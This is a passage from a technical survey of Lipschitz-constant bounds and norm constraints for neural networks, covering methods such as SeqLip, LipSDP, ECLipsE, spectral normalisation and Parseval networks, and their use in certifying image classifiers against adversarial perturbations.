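The lower bound is simple but takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and each one requires a matrix of 1,000 × 150,528 entries. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing these matrices once for every image takes almost as much computation as training a ResNet50 from scratch, so they used 200,000 images instead. On the smaller ResNet18, a sample of that size gave a lower bound that was, on average, about 10.5% below the value for the full training set.

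Both bounds rose sharply during training. In the two networks with one hidden layer whose product bounds grew 66-fold and 10-fold, the lower bound, taken from the slopes at the training examples, grew 63-fold and 40-fold. So multiplying norms doesn't by itself explain the growth in the product bound.

The gap between the two bounds was much larger for deep networks, reaching about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50 on ImageNet. It also widened late in training. In the curves Khromov and Singh fitted from epoch 60 onwards (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the product bound grew about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the lower bound grew by about 22%.

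They tested depth directly with the networks of one to five hidden layers described earlier. Their fitted curves imply the following changes when the depth doubles:

| Quantity | At initialisation | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | × 1.2 | × 10 |
| Largest gradient norm over the training set | × 0.17 | × 4.1 |
| Average gradient norm over the training set | × 0.14 | × 2.3 |

Before training, the gradients shrink with depth even though the product bound rises slightly. PyTorch's default initialisation would have this effect. After training, the largest gradient grows roughly as the square of the depth, while the product bound grows roughly as depth to the power 3.3. So depth seems to raise the true constant of trained networks, but more slowly than it raises the product bound. The networks had at most five hidden layers, so the experiment can't show whether this pattern continues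 in much deeper ones.

Width had a less regular effect. In small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lower bound rose from 148 with 5 channels to 756 with 10, then fell to 106 with 40. Khromov and Singh found that both bounds tend to peak near the size at which a network can only just fit its training data. They suggest that larger networks have enough spare capacity to fit the same data more smoothly.

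In Khromov and Singh's best evidence, which comes from a toy classifier with only two inputs, the true constant appears closer to the lower bound than to the product bound. The classifier's product bound was 389, and its lower bound from the training examples was 136. The largest slope among a million points spread densely over the whole input square was 144, 6% above the lower bound. The steepest slopes lay near the boundaries between classes, where there were also training examples.

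A dense search is impossible for images, so the researchers looked for steeper points in selected places. For ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradients, which shifted the distribution of gradient norms upwards by less than a factor of two. For six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they perturbed the training images with the PGD attack, which changed the lower bound by between −6% and +4.5%. The second test is limited because the attack searched for inputs with a high loss rather than a steep slope. Neither test produced a value near the product bound. The product bound probably overestimates the constant of a deep trained network by many orders of magnitude, although these searches can't prove it.

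### Why sampled gradients certify nothing

Dividing the margin by a lower bound on L estimated from sampled gradients does not give a certified radius, because the sample can miss the point where the network is steepest.

Random sampling can miss steep slopes even in small ReLU networks. A network with three hidden units can compute a function of one variable that is zero except on an interval of length 0.002, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0, with slopes of ±1,000. If that interval lies between 0 and 1, a hundred random points between 0 and 1 all miss it about 82% of the time. The sampled lower bound is then 0, although the true constant is 1,000. Steep regions can be even harder to find in high dimensions, where halving a region's width in each of 3,072 directions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷².

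The largest sampled gradient norm is a lower bound on the true global constant, so it limits the radius that any certificate based on that constant can guarantee. From Khromov and Singh's figures, this norm is about 279 for ResNet18 over the ImageNet training set. With a margin of 10, even a certificate that used the exact constant could guarantee a radius of at most 0.025, less than a fifth of the usual 36/255. A better upper bound is therefore not enough for a standard network, which also needs a smaller constant relative to its margins or a certificate that uses local constants.

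### Why exact computation is hard

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is on or off, and each pattern of on and off units gives a different linear map. For a network with two weight matrices, the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of W₂ · S · W₁ over all patterns S that some input produces. With 20 hidden units there are at most about a million patterns, which a computer can check, but with 100 there can be about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many.

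Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two weight matrices and a ReLU between them has a Lipschitz constant of at most a given number. No method can always decide this in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved in polynomial time. Their proof shows that such a method could also minimise a concave quadratic function over a high-dimensional cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

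NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so the exact Lipschitz constant may be easy to compute for some networks. It also does not rule out upper bounds that are quick to compute and much tighter than the product bound.

### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's own method, SeqLip, takes misalignment into account for one pair of neighbouring layers at a time. Any matrix amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along the axes and another rotation, written W = UΣVᵀ. SeqLip splits each stretch Σ into two equal steps, Σ^(1/2) · Σ^(1/2), and assigns one to the activation layer before it and one to the activation layer after it. The first and last weight matrices have only one neighbouring activation layer, which gets their whole stretch. For each activation layer in the middle of the network, the method then computes

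max over S of ‖Σ_{i+1}^(1/2) · V_{i+1}ᵀ · S · U_i · Σ_i^(1/2)‖,

where S may be any diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The product of these maxima is an upper bound on L, and it never exceeds the product bound. It can still be too high, because each maximum uses its own S and no single input need produce all of them together.

On the misaligned pair, SeqLip gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 1. On ten such pairs in a row, the product bound is over a million, but SeqLip gives 2 because only the first and last activation layers contribute a factor above one, √2 each.

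Finding each maximum requires a search over on-off patterns, so the exact version works only for narrow layers. For large networks, Scaman and Virmaux use heuristics. If a heuristic misses the true maximum, the factor it gives is too small, and the result is an estimate of the upper bound that is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### LipSDP

LipSDP, a method from 2019, avoids the search over patterns. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δy be the difference between the outputs. For each hidden unit, let Δv be the difference before ReLU and Δz the difference after it. ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so Δz always lies between 0 and Δv, and therefore

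Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each hidden unit a positive weight λ. It then looks for weights and a number F for which

‖Δx‖² − F · ‖Δy‖² ≥ Σ λ · Δz · (Δv − Δz)

holds whatever values Δx and the Δz take, with the sum running over all hidden units. For any real pair of inputs the right-hand side is at least zero. The left-hand side is then at least zero too, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖/√F and L is at most 1/√F.

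Every term in this condition is quadratic in the differences, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain symmetric matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Finding the largest F under this requirement is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle in polynomial time. The bound can be higher than the true constant because the condition also covers combinations of differences that no pair of inputs produces.

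LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate weight for every unit, and LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, which is faster but looser. On the misaligned pair, LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of exactly 1, with weights of 0.5 and 8 for the two hidden units. LipSDP-Layer must use the same weight for both and gives 2.125. A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds conditions that link pairs of units, but a counterexample later showed that its result isn't always an upper bound.

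The difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has one row for every input and hidden unit in the network. For CIFAR-10 images and ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, it has 13,072 rows and 171 million entries, and a solver must process it many times.

### ECLipsE

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split this large problem into one small problem per layer. Put the weights λ for layer i into a diagonal matrix Λ_i, start with M₀ equal to the identity matrix, and compute

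M_i = Λ_i − ¼ · Λ_i · W_i · M_{i−1}⁻¹ · W_iᵀ · Λ_i.

The paper proves that the large matrix meets LipSDP's condition exactly when every M_i has only strictly positive eigenvalues and the last M_i also satisfies a condition involving F. Requiring strict positivity makes no practical difference to the bound. The technique resembles solving a system of equations by eliminating one group of variables at a time.

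If the input changes by a distance of at most 1, the resulting change at layer i lies inside the ellipsoid of vectors z with zᵀM_i z ≤ 1. The product bound uses a ball instead, which has the same radius in every direction and so discards the information about which directions the earlier layers stretched. Because the ellipsoid keeps that information, stretching one of its short directions in the next layer has little effect on the bound.

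For given weights the split is exact. What can make the result looser is that the method chooses the weights for one layer at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani offer two ways to do this. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, choosing weights that keep the ellipsoid short in the directions that the next layer stretches most. ECLipsE-Fast uses a single weight per layer, given by the formula

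λ_i = 2 / ‖W_i · M_{i−1}⁻¹ · W_iᵀ‖,

and needs no semidefinite program at all. Its result never exceeds the product bound, because this choice always gives an ellipsoid that fits inside the ball.

In the misaligned pair, the first layer turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of 2 and 0.5. ECLipsE finds exactly this ellipse, and the second layer then turns it back into a circle of radius 1. ECLipsE-Fast finds a wider ellipse with half-axes of 2 and 1.44. The second layer doubles the 1.44, which gives a bound of 2.87. For two and for 20 misaligned layers, with ReLU between them, the bounds compare as follows:

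| Bound | 2 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.87 | about 2,540 |
| SeqLip, solved exactly | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 1 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 |

At 20 layers, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is about 400 times smaller than the product bound, but it still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.46 per layer instead of 2. This example is an extreme case of misalignment, so the improvement on a real network may be quite different.

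For the network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, ECLipsE solves ten problems with matrices of 2,000 rows instead of one with 13,072, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to depth. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks, with bounds very close to those of earlier methods and sometimes better. ECLipsE's bounds can't be tighter than those of a fully solved LipSDP-Neuron, because LipSDP-Neuron also allows the weights that ECLipsE uses. The better results must therefore come from comparisons with a looser variant or a different method.

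### Local versions

All these bounds are global, so they allow every unit to switch between on and off. Inside a small ball around one image, many units can't switch. Suppose a unit in the first layer has a value of 0.8 before ReLU, and its weight row has Euclidean norm 2. Within a distance of 0.1 of the image, that value changes by at most 0.2, so the unit stays on and its slope is 1. Within 0.5, the value could change by as much as 1, so the unit might switch off.

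LipSDP's inequality has a version for any range of slopes, and a narrower range gives a tighter bound. Local versions of ECLipsE, which appeared from 2025 onwards, work out the range of slopes each unit can have inside the ball and then apply the layer-by-layer method with those ranges. If no unit can switch, the network is linear inside the ball, and its local constant is the norm of its matrix of partial derivatives at the image. A single gradient computation then gives a valid certificate for radii up to that of the ball, because the range calculation has already established that these derivatives are the same throughout it.

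## Penalising or capping the norm of each layer

The most direct way to control the product bound is to keep each layer's norm small during training. A norm penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the norms, so training balances small norms against fitting the data. A norm cap sets a limit c and shrinks any weight matrix whose norm exceeds c.

With either method, one can compute the layer norms after training and use their product in a certificate. Only a cap limits that product in advance. If each of D layers has norm at most c, the product is at most c^D, whatever the training data. A penalty guarantees no such limit, because training can still produce a large norm if that improves the fit enough. If the resulting bound is too high, one has to retrain the network with a stronger penalty.

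### Weight decay and the spectral norm penalty

Weight decay, the most common norm penalty, adds

(λ/2) · Σ ‖W_i‖_F²

to the loss. Here ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of W, the sum Σ runs over the layers, and λ sets the strength. The squared entries of a matrix add up to the same total as its squared singular values, so weight decay acts on every direction. With learning rate η, each update multiplies W by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks all the singular values in the same proportion.

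Penalising the norm of each layer can greatly reduce accuracy. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), weight decay reduced the Lipschitz bound of a small MNIST network from 140.6 to 15.3, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.4%. The cross-entropy on the training data rose from 0.10 to 0.27, which suggests that the margins shrank too. Another network, trained under a constraint similar to LipSDP's, had a bound of 9.8 and an accuracy of 97.1%. So a small bound doesn't have to reduce accuracy on this task, and the drop came from the way weight decay reduces the bound.

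Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise only the largest singular value of each matrix:

(λ/2) · Σ ‖W_i‖².

The gradient of this term for one layer is ‖W‖ · uvᵀ, where u and v are the top left and right singular vectors. A gradient step on the penalty shrinks the largest singular value by a fraction ηλ and leaves the others unchanged. The layer can still pass on information in the other directions, which weight decay would weaken.

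Yoshida and Miyato wanted better accuracy on new images, and didn't compute certificates. They tested four combinations of network and dataset. With 4,096 images per update, their penalty gave the highest test accuracy in all four. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, for example, it reached 88.5%, against 86.3% for weight decay and 85.8% for no penalty. With 64 images per update, weight decay did slightly better in two of the four.

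### The Parseval penalty

*Parseval Networks* penalises the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix I:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖².

For a square matrix, this is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Minimising it fully after every update would be expensive, so the method takes a single step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The matrix WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, and its singular values are the cubes of those of W. The step therefore changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²). As long as β is small, values above one shrink and values below one grow.

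Take the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which has singular values 1.5 and 0.5, and let β = 0.2. Then:

- WWᵀ has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25).
- WWᵀW has rows (1.75, 1.625) and (1.625, 1.75).
- 1.2W − 0.2WWᵀW has rows (0.85, 0.275) and (0.275, 0.85).

The new matrix has singular values 0.85 + 0.275 = 1.125 and 0.85 − 0.275 = 0.575, both closer to one than before. A second step gives about 1.065 and 0.652.

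In the CIFAR experiments β was only 0.0003. One step then moves a singular value of 1.5 to about 1.4994, and the next gradient update can push it back up. The singular values of the trained matrices clustered tightly around one, but the method doesn't guarantee that they stay at or below one. It is therefore a penalty, even though it is meant to hold the norms at one. Repeating the step with β = ½ gives the simplest form of Björck orthogonalisation, which, as Luo and colleagues explain, converges to the nearest orthogonal matrix. Later methods use Björck orthogonalisation to build orthogonal layers.

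*Parseval Networks* also changes the residual blocks. Each block computes a weighted average of x and g(x), with learned weights that add up to one, instead of the sum x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the block, and the network's bound no longer grows by a factor of 1 + K per block.

### Penalties on the input gradient

A gradient penalty acts on the network's slope instead of its weights. One version adds

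(λ/K) · Σ ‖J(x_k)‖_F²

to the loss, where J(x_k) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the scores at training example x_k, and K is the number of examples. This takes the alignment between layers into account, since J describes the whole network. It is also expensive, because training has to differentiate the derivatives again with respect to the weights.

The penalty acts only at the points where it measures the slope. The network can be as steep as before between them, so the penalty, like the sampled gradients described earlier, does not give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to a penalty that pushes the gradient's length towards 1 at points between real and generated images. Those points move as the image generator changes, so the penalty's effect changes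 too.

Yoshida and Miyato measured the gradient of the loss as a network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. The gradient shrank at the training images but grew at the test images. It shrank partly because the loss flattens out once the network classifies an example confidently. Still, a penalty computed only at training images would have had less and less to correct while the gradient at the test images grew.

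### Power iteration

Capping the norm requires computing every layer's spectral norm after every update, and a full singular value decomposition each time would be too slow. Power iteration estimates the norm with matrix-vector multiplications instead. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv. Each round multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by the square of the matching singular value, so the direction that W stretches most comes to dominate v. The estimate of the norm is then ‖Wv‖/‖v‖.

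Suppose W has singular values 3 and 2, and v starts with equal components along the two directions. The first estimate is 2.55. After one round the components are in the ratio 9 to 4 and the estimate is 2.86. After two rounds it is 2.97, and after three it is 2.99. The estimate never exceeds 3, the norm of W, because W cannot stretch any vector by a larger factor. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together.

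The weights change little in one update, so the final v from the previous update is a good starting point for the next. Yoshida and Miyato found that one round per update was enough in their experiments. An underestimate is good enough for guiding training, but dividing by it in a certificate may give a certified radius that is too large.

### Spectral normalisation and projection

Spectral normalisation, introduced by Miyato and colleagues, replaces each weight matrix in the network with

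W / ‖W‖,

which has norm one. If the activation functions also have constant 1, so does the whole network, or less. Training adjusts W, but the network uses only the divided version, so the gradient takes the division into account. Miyato and colleagues show that this has the same effect as adding a penalty on the top singular direction whose strength adapts to the data.

They designed the method for generative adversarial networks, not for certifying classifiers. In this setup, one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Keeping the discriminator's Lipschitz constant small made training more stable and improved the generated images.

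Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, treat the cap as a constraint on training. They take an ordinary gradient step and then project the weights back inside the limit. The simplest rule is

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/c),

which leaves W alone if its norm is at most c and otherwise scales it down to c. Unlike spectral normalisation, it never enlarges a matrix. Gouk and colleagues also wanted to reduce overfitting. They found that their cap worked about as well as other methods for this purpose, and that combining it with them improved the results further.

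Scaling down a whole matrix also weakens the directions that were already within the limit c. Clipping avoids this by lowering only the singular values above c. The table compares these methods on a matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 0.5. It shows the three penalties after one step with ηλ or β equal to 0.1, and the caps with c = 1.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 |
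| Spectral norm penalty | 1.8, 1, 0.5 |
| Parseval step | 1.4, 1, 0.54 |
| Spectral normalisation or rescaling | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Clipping | 1, 1, 0.5 |

The small singular values matter because signals have to pass through every layer. Scaling random Gaussian layers down to norm one, as described earlier, shrinks the margins as much as it shrinks the bound. Capping the norms therefore gives useful certificates only if training also raises the smaller singular values.

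Miyato and colleagues criticise Parseval-type penalties for destroying information by forcing all the singular values to one. Their own method lets the singular values differ, which helps if some directions carry only noise. For a certificate, though, the network loses margin at every layer where a direction it needs has a singular value below one.

### Reshaping a kernel gives the wrong norm

Spectral normalisation and Yoshida and Miyato's penalty both originally used a shortcut for convolutions. A layer with a input channels, b output channels and 3 × 3 kernels has 9ab weights. The shortcut arranges them in a b × 9a matrix U and computes its spectral norm. But U maps a single 3 × 3 window of the input to a single output position, while the layer applies U at every position, to windows that overlap.

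A kernel that blurs a one-channel image by averaging each 3 × 3 window has nine weights of 1/9, so the matrix U is a single row of length √(9/81) = 1/3. If the kernel wraps around at the edges, blurring leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged, so the layer's true norm is 1. Spectral normalisation with the shortcut would divide the weights by 1/3, giving the layer a norm of 3 instead of the intended 1. Ten such layers would multiply a uniform image by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while the supposed bound is 1.

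The true norm is at least the norm of U, because an input that is zero outside one window can already be stretched by that much. For a 3 × 3 kernel, it is at most three times the norm of U, because each input value appears in at most nine windows, which can increase the Euclidean length by a factor of at most √9. *Parseval Networks* uses this upper bound to get a valid limit. It keeps the singular values of U near one and divides the layer's output by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel. This makes some layers shrink signals unnecessarily. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel whose only non-zero weight is a 1 in the centre would pass the image through unchanged, but the added division divides every pixel value by three.

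Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen kernels and found them very different in every case. So they run power iteration through the convolution itself. Multiplying by W is an ordinary convolution, and multiplying by Wᵀ is a transposed convolution, which backpropagation already uses. This avoids building the huge matrix, accounts for padding and stride automatically, and processes only one vector per iteration instead of a whole batch of images.

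### One limit for the network or one for each layer

Capping every layer's norm at the same value seems stricter than necessary, because the certificate depends only on the product of the norms. Couellan (2019) makes this argument in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*. A limit on the product lets one layer have a large norm if another has a small one. For example, in a network with two layers of one weight each, the limit |w₁| · |w₂| ≤ 1 allows w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.25, but capping each weight's magnitude at 1 does not.

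For plain ReLU networks, however, the extra weight settings add no new functions. Rescaling the layers of such a network can always make their norms equal without changing the function or the product of the norms. A cap of c on each of D layers therefore allows exactly the same functions as a limit of c^D on the product, so any advantage of limiting the product must come from easier training.

The advantage does exist for other architectures. Sigmoid doesn't allow this rescaling, because doubling its input doesn't double its output. In a residual network, the skip connection has a fixed weight of one, so one can shift norm between the layers inside a branch but not freely between blocks. A limit on the product of the factors (1 + K_i) then allows one block to have a large Lipschitz constant if many others have small ones, which equal limits per block would rule out.

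Couellan tested the idea on a small ReLU network that predicts house prices in Boston. A penalty on the product of the norms gave a lower error than separate penalties for each layer, including when he added random noise to the test inputs. The layer norms were 3.46, 1.79 and 1.98 with the product penalty, and 2.51, 1.63 and 3.32 with the separate ones. Their products, 12.3 and 13.5, were both higher than the 10.0 of the network without any penalty, so the better predictions didn't come from a smaller bound. Results on one small dataset are also weak evidence about image classifiers. Later methods include a bound for the whole network in the loss, together with the margins.

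### Accuracy under attack is not a certificate

Of these early methods, *Parseval Networks* came closest to measuring robustness. The researchers trained 28-layer residual networks and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations whose Euclidean length is about 1% or 2.2% of the image's own length:

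| Network | No attack | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Standard, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |

The Parseval network did better than the standard one without losing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the improvement at 1% was larger, from 44.6% to 55.4%. But on CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, helped more than the norm penalty.

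Like any accuracy measured under attack, these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, not certified accuracies. The bounds are probably loose, because this attack takes a single step using the gradient at the original image. Brau and colleagues describe how defences have repeatedly worked against existing attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A certificate at the same radius would have remained valid under any later attack.

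### Do large layer norms hurt robustness?

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, question the usual reason for reducing layer norms. They argue that large layer norms need not make the global Lipschitz constant large, and that a large global constant need not make the local constants around images large. The usual argument relies on both steps to conclude that large layer norms make predictions easy to change.

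For the step from layer norms to the global constant, they prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, a network that multiplies a number by 1,000, applies ReLU, multiplies by −1,000 and applies ReLU again always outputs zero. For the step from the global to the local constant, they prove that if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, some network classifies every image correctly and robustly at distance ε and still has an arbitrarily large global constant, because its steep regions can lie where there are no images.

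They also trained four types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using weight decay, singular value clipping and two versions of a penalty of their own. To measure robustness they used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. At per-pixel limits of 4/255 and 8/255, accuracy was close to zero with every method, so they compared the networks at 1/255. The last column below gives the best result among all 16 combinations of method and strength:

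| Network | No regularisation | Strongest weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 43.2% |
| SENet | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 38.2% |
| RegNet | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 34.3% |

The strongest setting of every method reduced accuracy under attack in all four networks. Milder settings sometimes helped. For example, clipping at 1.5 raised ResNet's accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 43.2%. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since they are the best of many attempts. Liang and Huang also measured the layer norms of adversarially trained networks, which are much more robust, and found them about as large as those of ordinary networks, or larger.

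Batch normalisation may explain part of this. ResNet, SENet and RegNet normally apply it after each convolution, where it cancels the scale of the convolution's weights. Halving a convolution's norm therefore leaves the network's output almost unchanged, so the experiment may have reduced the norms in these networks without reducing their Lipschitz constants.

The theoretical argument is correct, but it concerns robustness and not certification. A network with large norms may resist every attack, but the product bound can't prove that it does. This is true of adversarially trained networks. Certifying a radius from the margin requires a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the product bound is only useful for this when the norms are small.

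Liang and Huang also attacked a network by Li and colleagues whose orthogonal layers give it a Lipschitz constant of 1. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the network's accuracy was 8.4%, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. This doesn't contradict the network's certificates, because Li and colleagues certified it only for a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Covering every change within the per-pixel limit would take a radius of 1.74, as calculated earlier, which is about twelve times as large.

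### Norm limits in transformers

The largest test of norm caps so far was on language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the architecture most language models use, while limiting the norm of every weight matrix throughout training.

Their results depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With the widely used AdamW, an update can have any spectral norm. Another optimiser, Muon, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. This turns weight decay from a penalty into a cap. If W has norm at most 1/λ before an update, its norm afterwards is at most

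(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

Newhouse and colleagues also developed a fast approximation to clipping called spectral soft cap. It replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³, and then t with t + αt³. Like the Parseval step, this needs only matrix multiplications. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while one of 0.5 falls only to 0.499. They prove that, with Muon, a suitable α always keeps the norm within the chosen limit.

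They first tried the method on small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10. A network trained with Muon and soft cap had a product bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both were about 45% accurate. These bounds are for distances measured as the root mean square of a vector's entries. With 3,072 inputs and ten scores, the equivalent bounds for Euclidean distance are about 0.87 and 435. The network with the lower bound also lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

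Transformers need further changes, because standard attention, the operation that combines information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention, removed the normalisation layers and replaced each residual sum with the average

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x),

where N is the number of layers. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's plays had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the text correctly. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on text from the internet, and measured how often each one predicted the next token (a word or part of a word):

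| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (baseline) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Matching the baseline required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. Averaging the residual blocks keeps the bound from growing with depth only if each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Norm limits of 8 or 16 allow far larger constants and also let the inputs to the attention layers grow, which further raises the bound on attention.

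The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than its bound of 10²⁶⁴. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The same architecture also failed to train without the norm limits. But a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to provide a useful guarantee, and the only large model with a small bound, which had every norm limited to 1, had little more than half the baseline's accuracy.

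## What a network with Lipschitz constant one can represent

The language model with every norm limited to 1 lost almost half of its accuracy. The evidence suggests that this happened because layers with capped norms are a poor way to build functions with a small Lipschitz constant, rather than because such functions are too limited to classify well.

### Signed distance

Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, so in principle, requiring a constant of one doesn't reduce accuracy. But rescaling alone doesn't increase the certified radii. The important question is whether a 1-Lipschitz function can have both the right decision boundary and large margins.

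*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can. Suppose there are two classes and the sign of a single score f gives the prediction. The certified radius is then |f(x)|/L, without the √2, because there is only one score. Now let f be the signed distance to the boundary, which is the distance from x to the nearest boundary point, with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other.

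The signed distance to a boundary is 1-Lipschitz however complicated the boundary is. If two inputs lie on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most the length of that line.

For example, let one class be the inside of a circle of radius 1. The signed distance to the boundary is 1 − ‖x‖, so a point 0.3 from the centre has a score of 0.7, which is its distance to the other class. The function 100(1 − ‖x‖²) has the same boundary, but its slope there is 200. The constraint therefore limits the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary.

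The certificates from the signed distance are also the best possible, because each certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. The same holds for several classes if each class's score is the signed distance to the edge of its region. An image at distance d from the nearest other class then scores d for its own class and −d for that class, so its margin is 2d. Dividing by 2, as explained earlier for separate 1-Lipschitz scores, again gives a certified radius of d.

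Béthune and colleagues also tested how much such networks can fit in practice by training a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels. It reached 99.96% training accuracy. Since random labels have no pattern, the network had to memorise them.

### What finite data and training leave open

Nobody can write down the signed distance for real images, because it depends on the true boundary between the classes. Training uses only a finite set of labelled images, so a function with wide margins on those images may still be wrong on new ones. The network that memorised random labels is an extreme example.

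Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin m can learn from a finite sample, with a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the network. They conclude that making the network larger doesn't risk overfitting. But the bound grows exponentially with the input dimension d, so it gives no useful guarantee for images. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 and a margin of 0.5, the VC dimension, which determines the required sample size, is at least 2ᵈ, or 2³⁰⁷² for CIFAR images.

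The training loss can also make 1-Lipschitz networks look less capable than they are. If two images of different classes are 3 apart, their scores can be at best 1.5 and −1.5, and the sigmoid turns 1.5 into a probability of only 82%. The cross-entropy loss is still high at that probability, so training keeps pushing to widen the margin, even when this worsens the scores of harder images. Multiplying the scores by 10 inside the loss raises the probability to above 99.9999%, so training can concentrate on images near the boundary. After tuning the loss in this way, Béthune and colleagues got 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network. They also found that settings with higher accuracy gave lower certified robustness.

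### Why capped ReLU networks fall short

These arguments concern 1-Lipschitz functions in general, but a particular architecture may be unable to represent some of them. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) shows that this happens with ReLU networks when every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1.

The absolute value |x| is the simplest example. It has constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly as

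|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x|. The first layer sends x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two values after the ReLU. Each layer has norm √2, so the product of the norms bounds the Lipschitz constant by 2, although the true constant is 1. Dividing each layer by √2 to bring its norm down to one changes the output to |x|/2, which has half the slope.

No other choice of weights with one hidden layer does better. Let hidden unit i have input weight wᵢ and output weight vᵢ. Only the units with positive wᵢ are active far to the right, and only those with negative wᵢ are active far to the left. The slopes at the two ends therefore differ by Σ vᵢ|wᵢ|, which is at most ‖v‖ · ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The slopes of |x| at the two ends are 1 and −1, which differ by 2.

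Anil and colleagues prove a version for any depth. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and every activation function acts on one coordinate at a time, never decreases and has Lipschitz constant at most 1. If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. In backpropagation, the gradient starts at the output with length 1 and no layer can lengthen it, so it must keep that length at every layer to reach the input with length 1. A ReLU unit that is off sets its part of the gradient to zero, so every unit that affects the output must be on for almost every input, which makes the network linear.

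The signed distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so a capped ReLU network can represent it exactly only when the boundary is flat. Adding layers can improve the approximation, but it helped only a little in the experiments described below.

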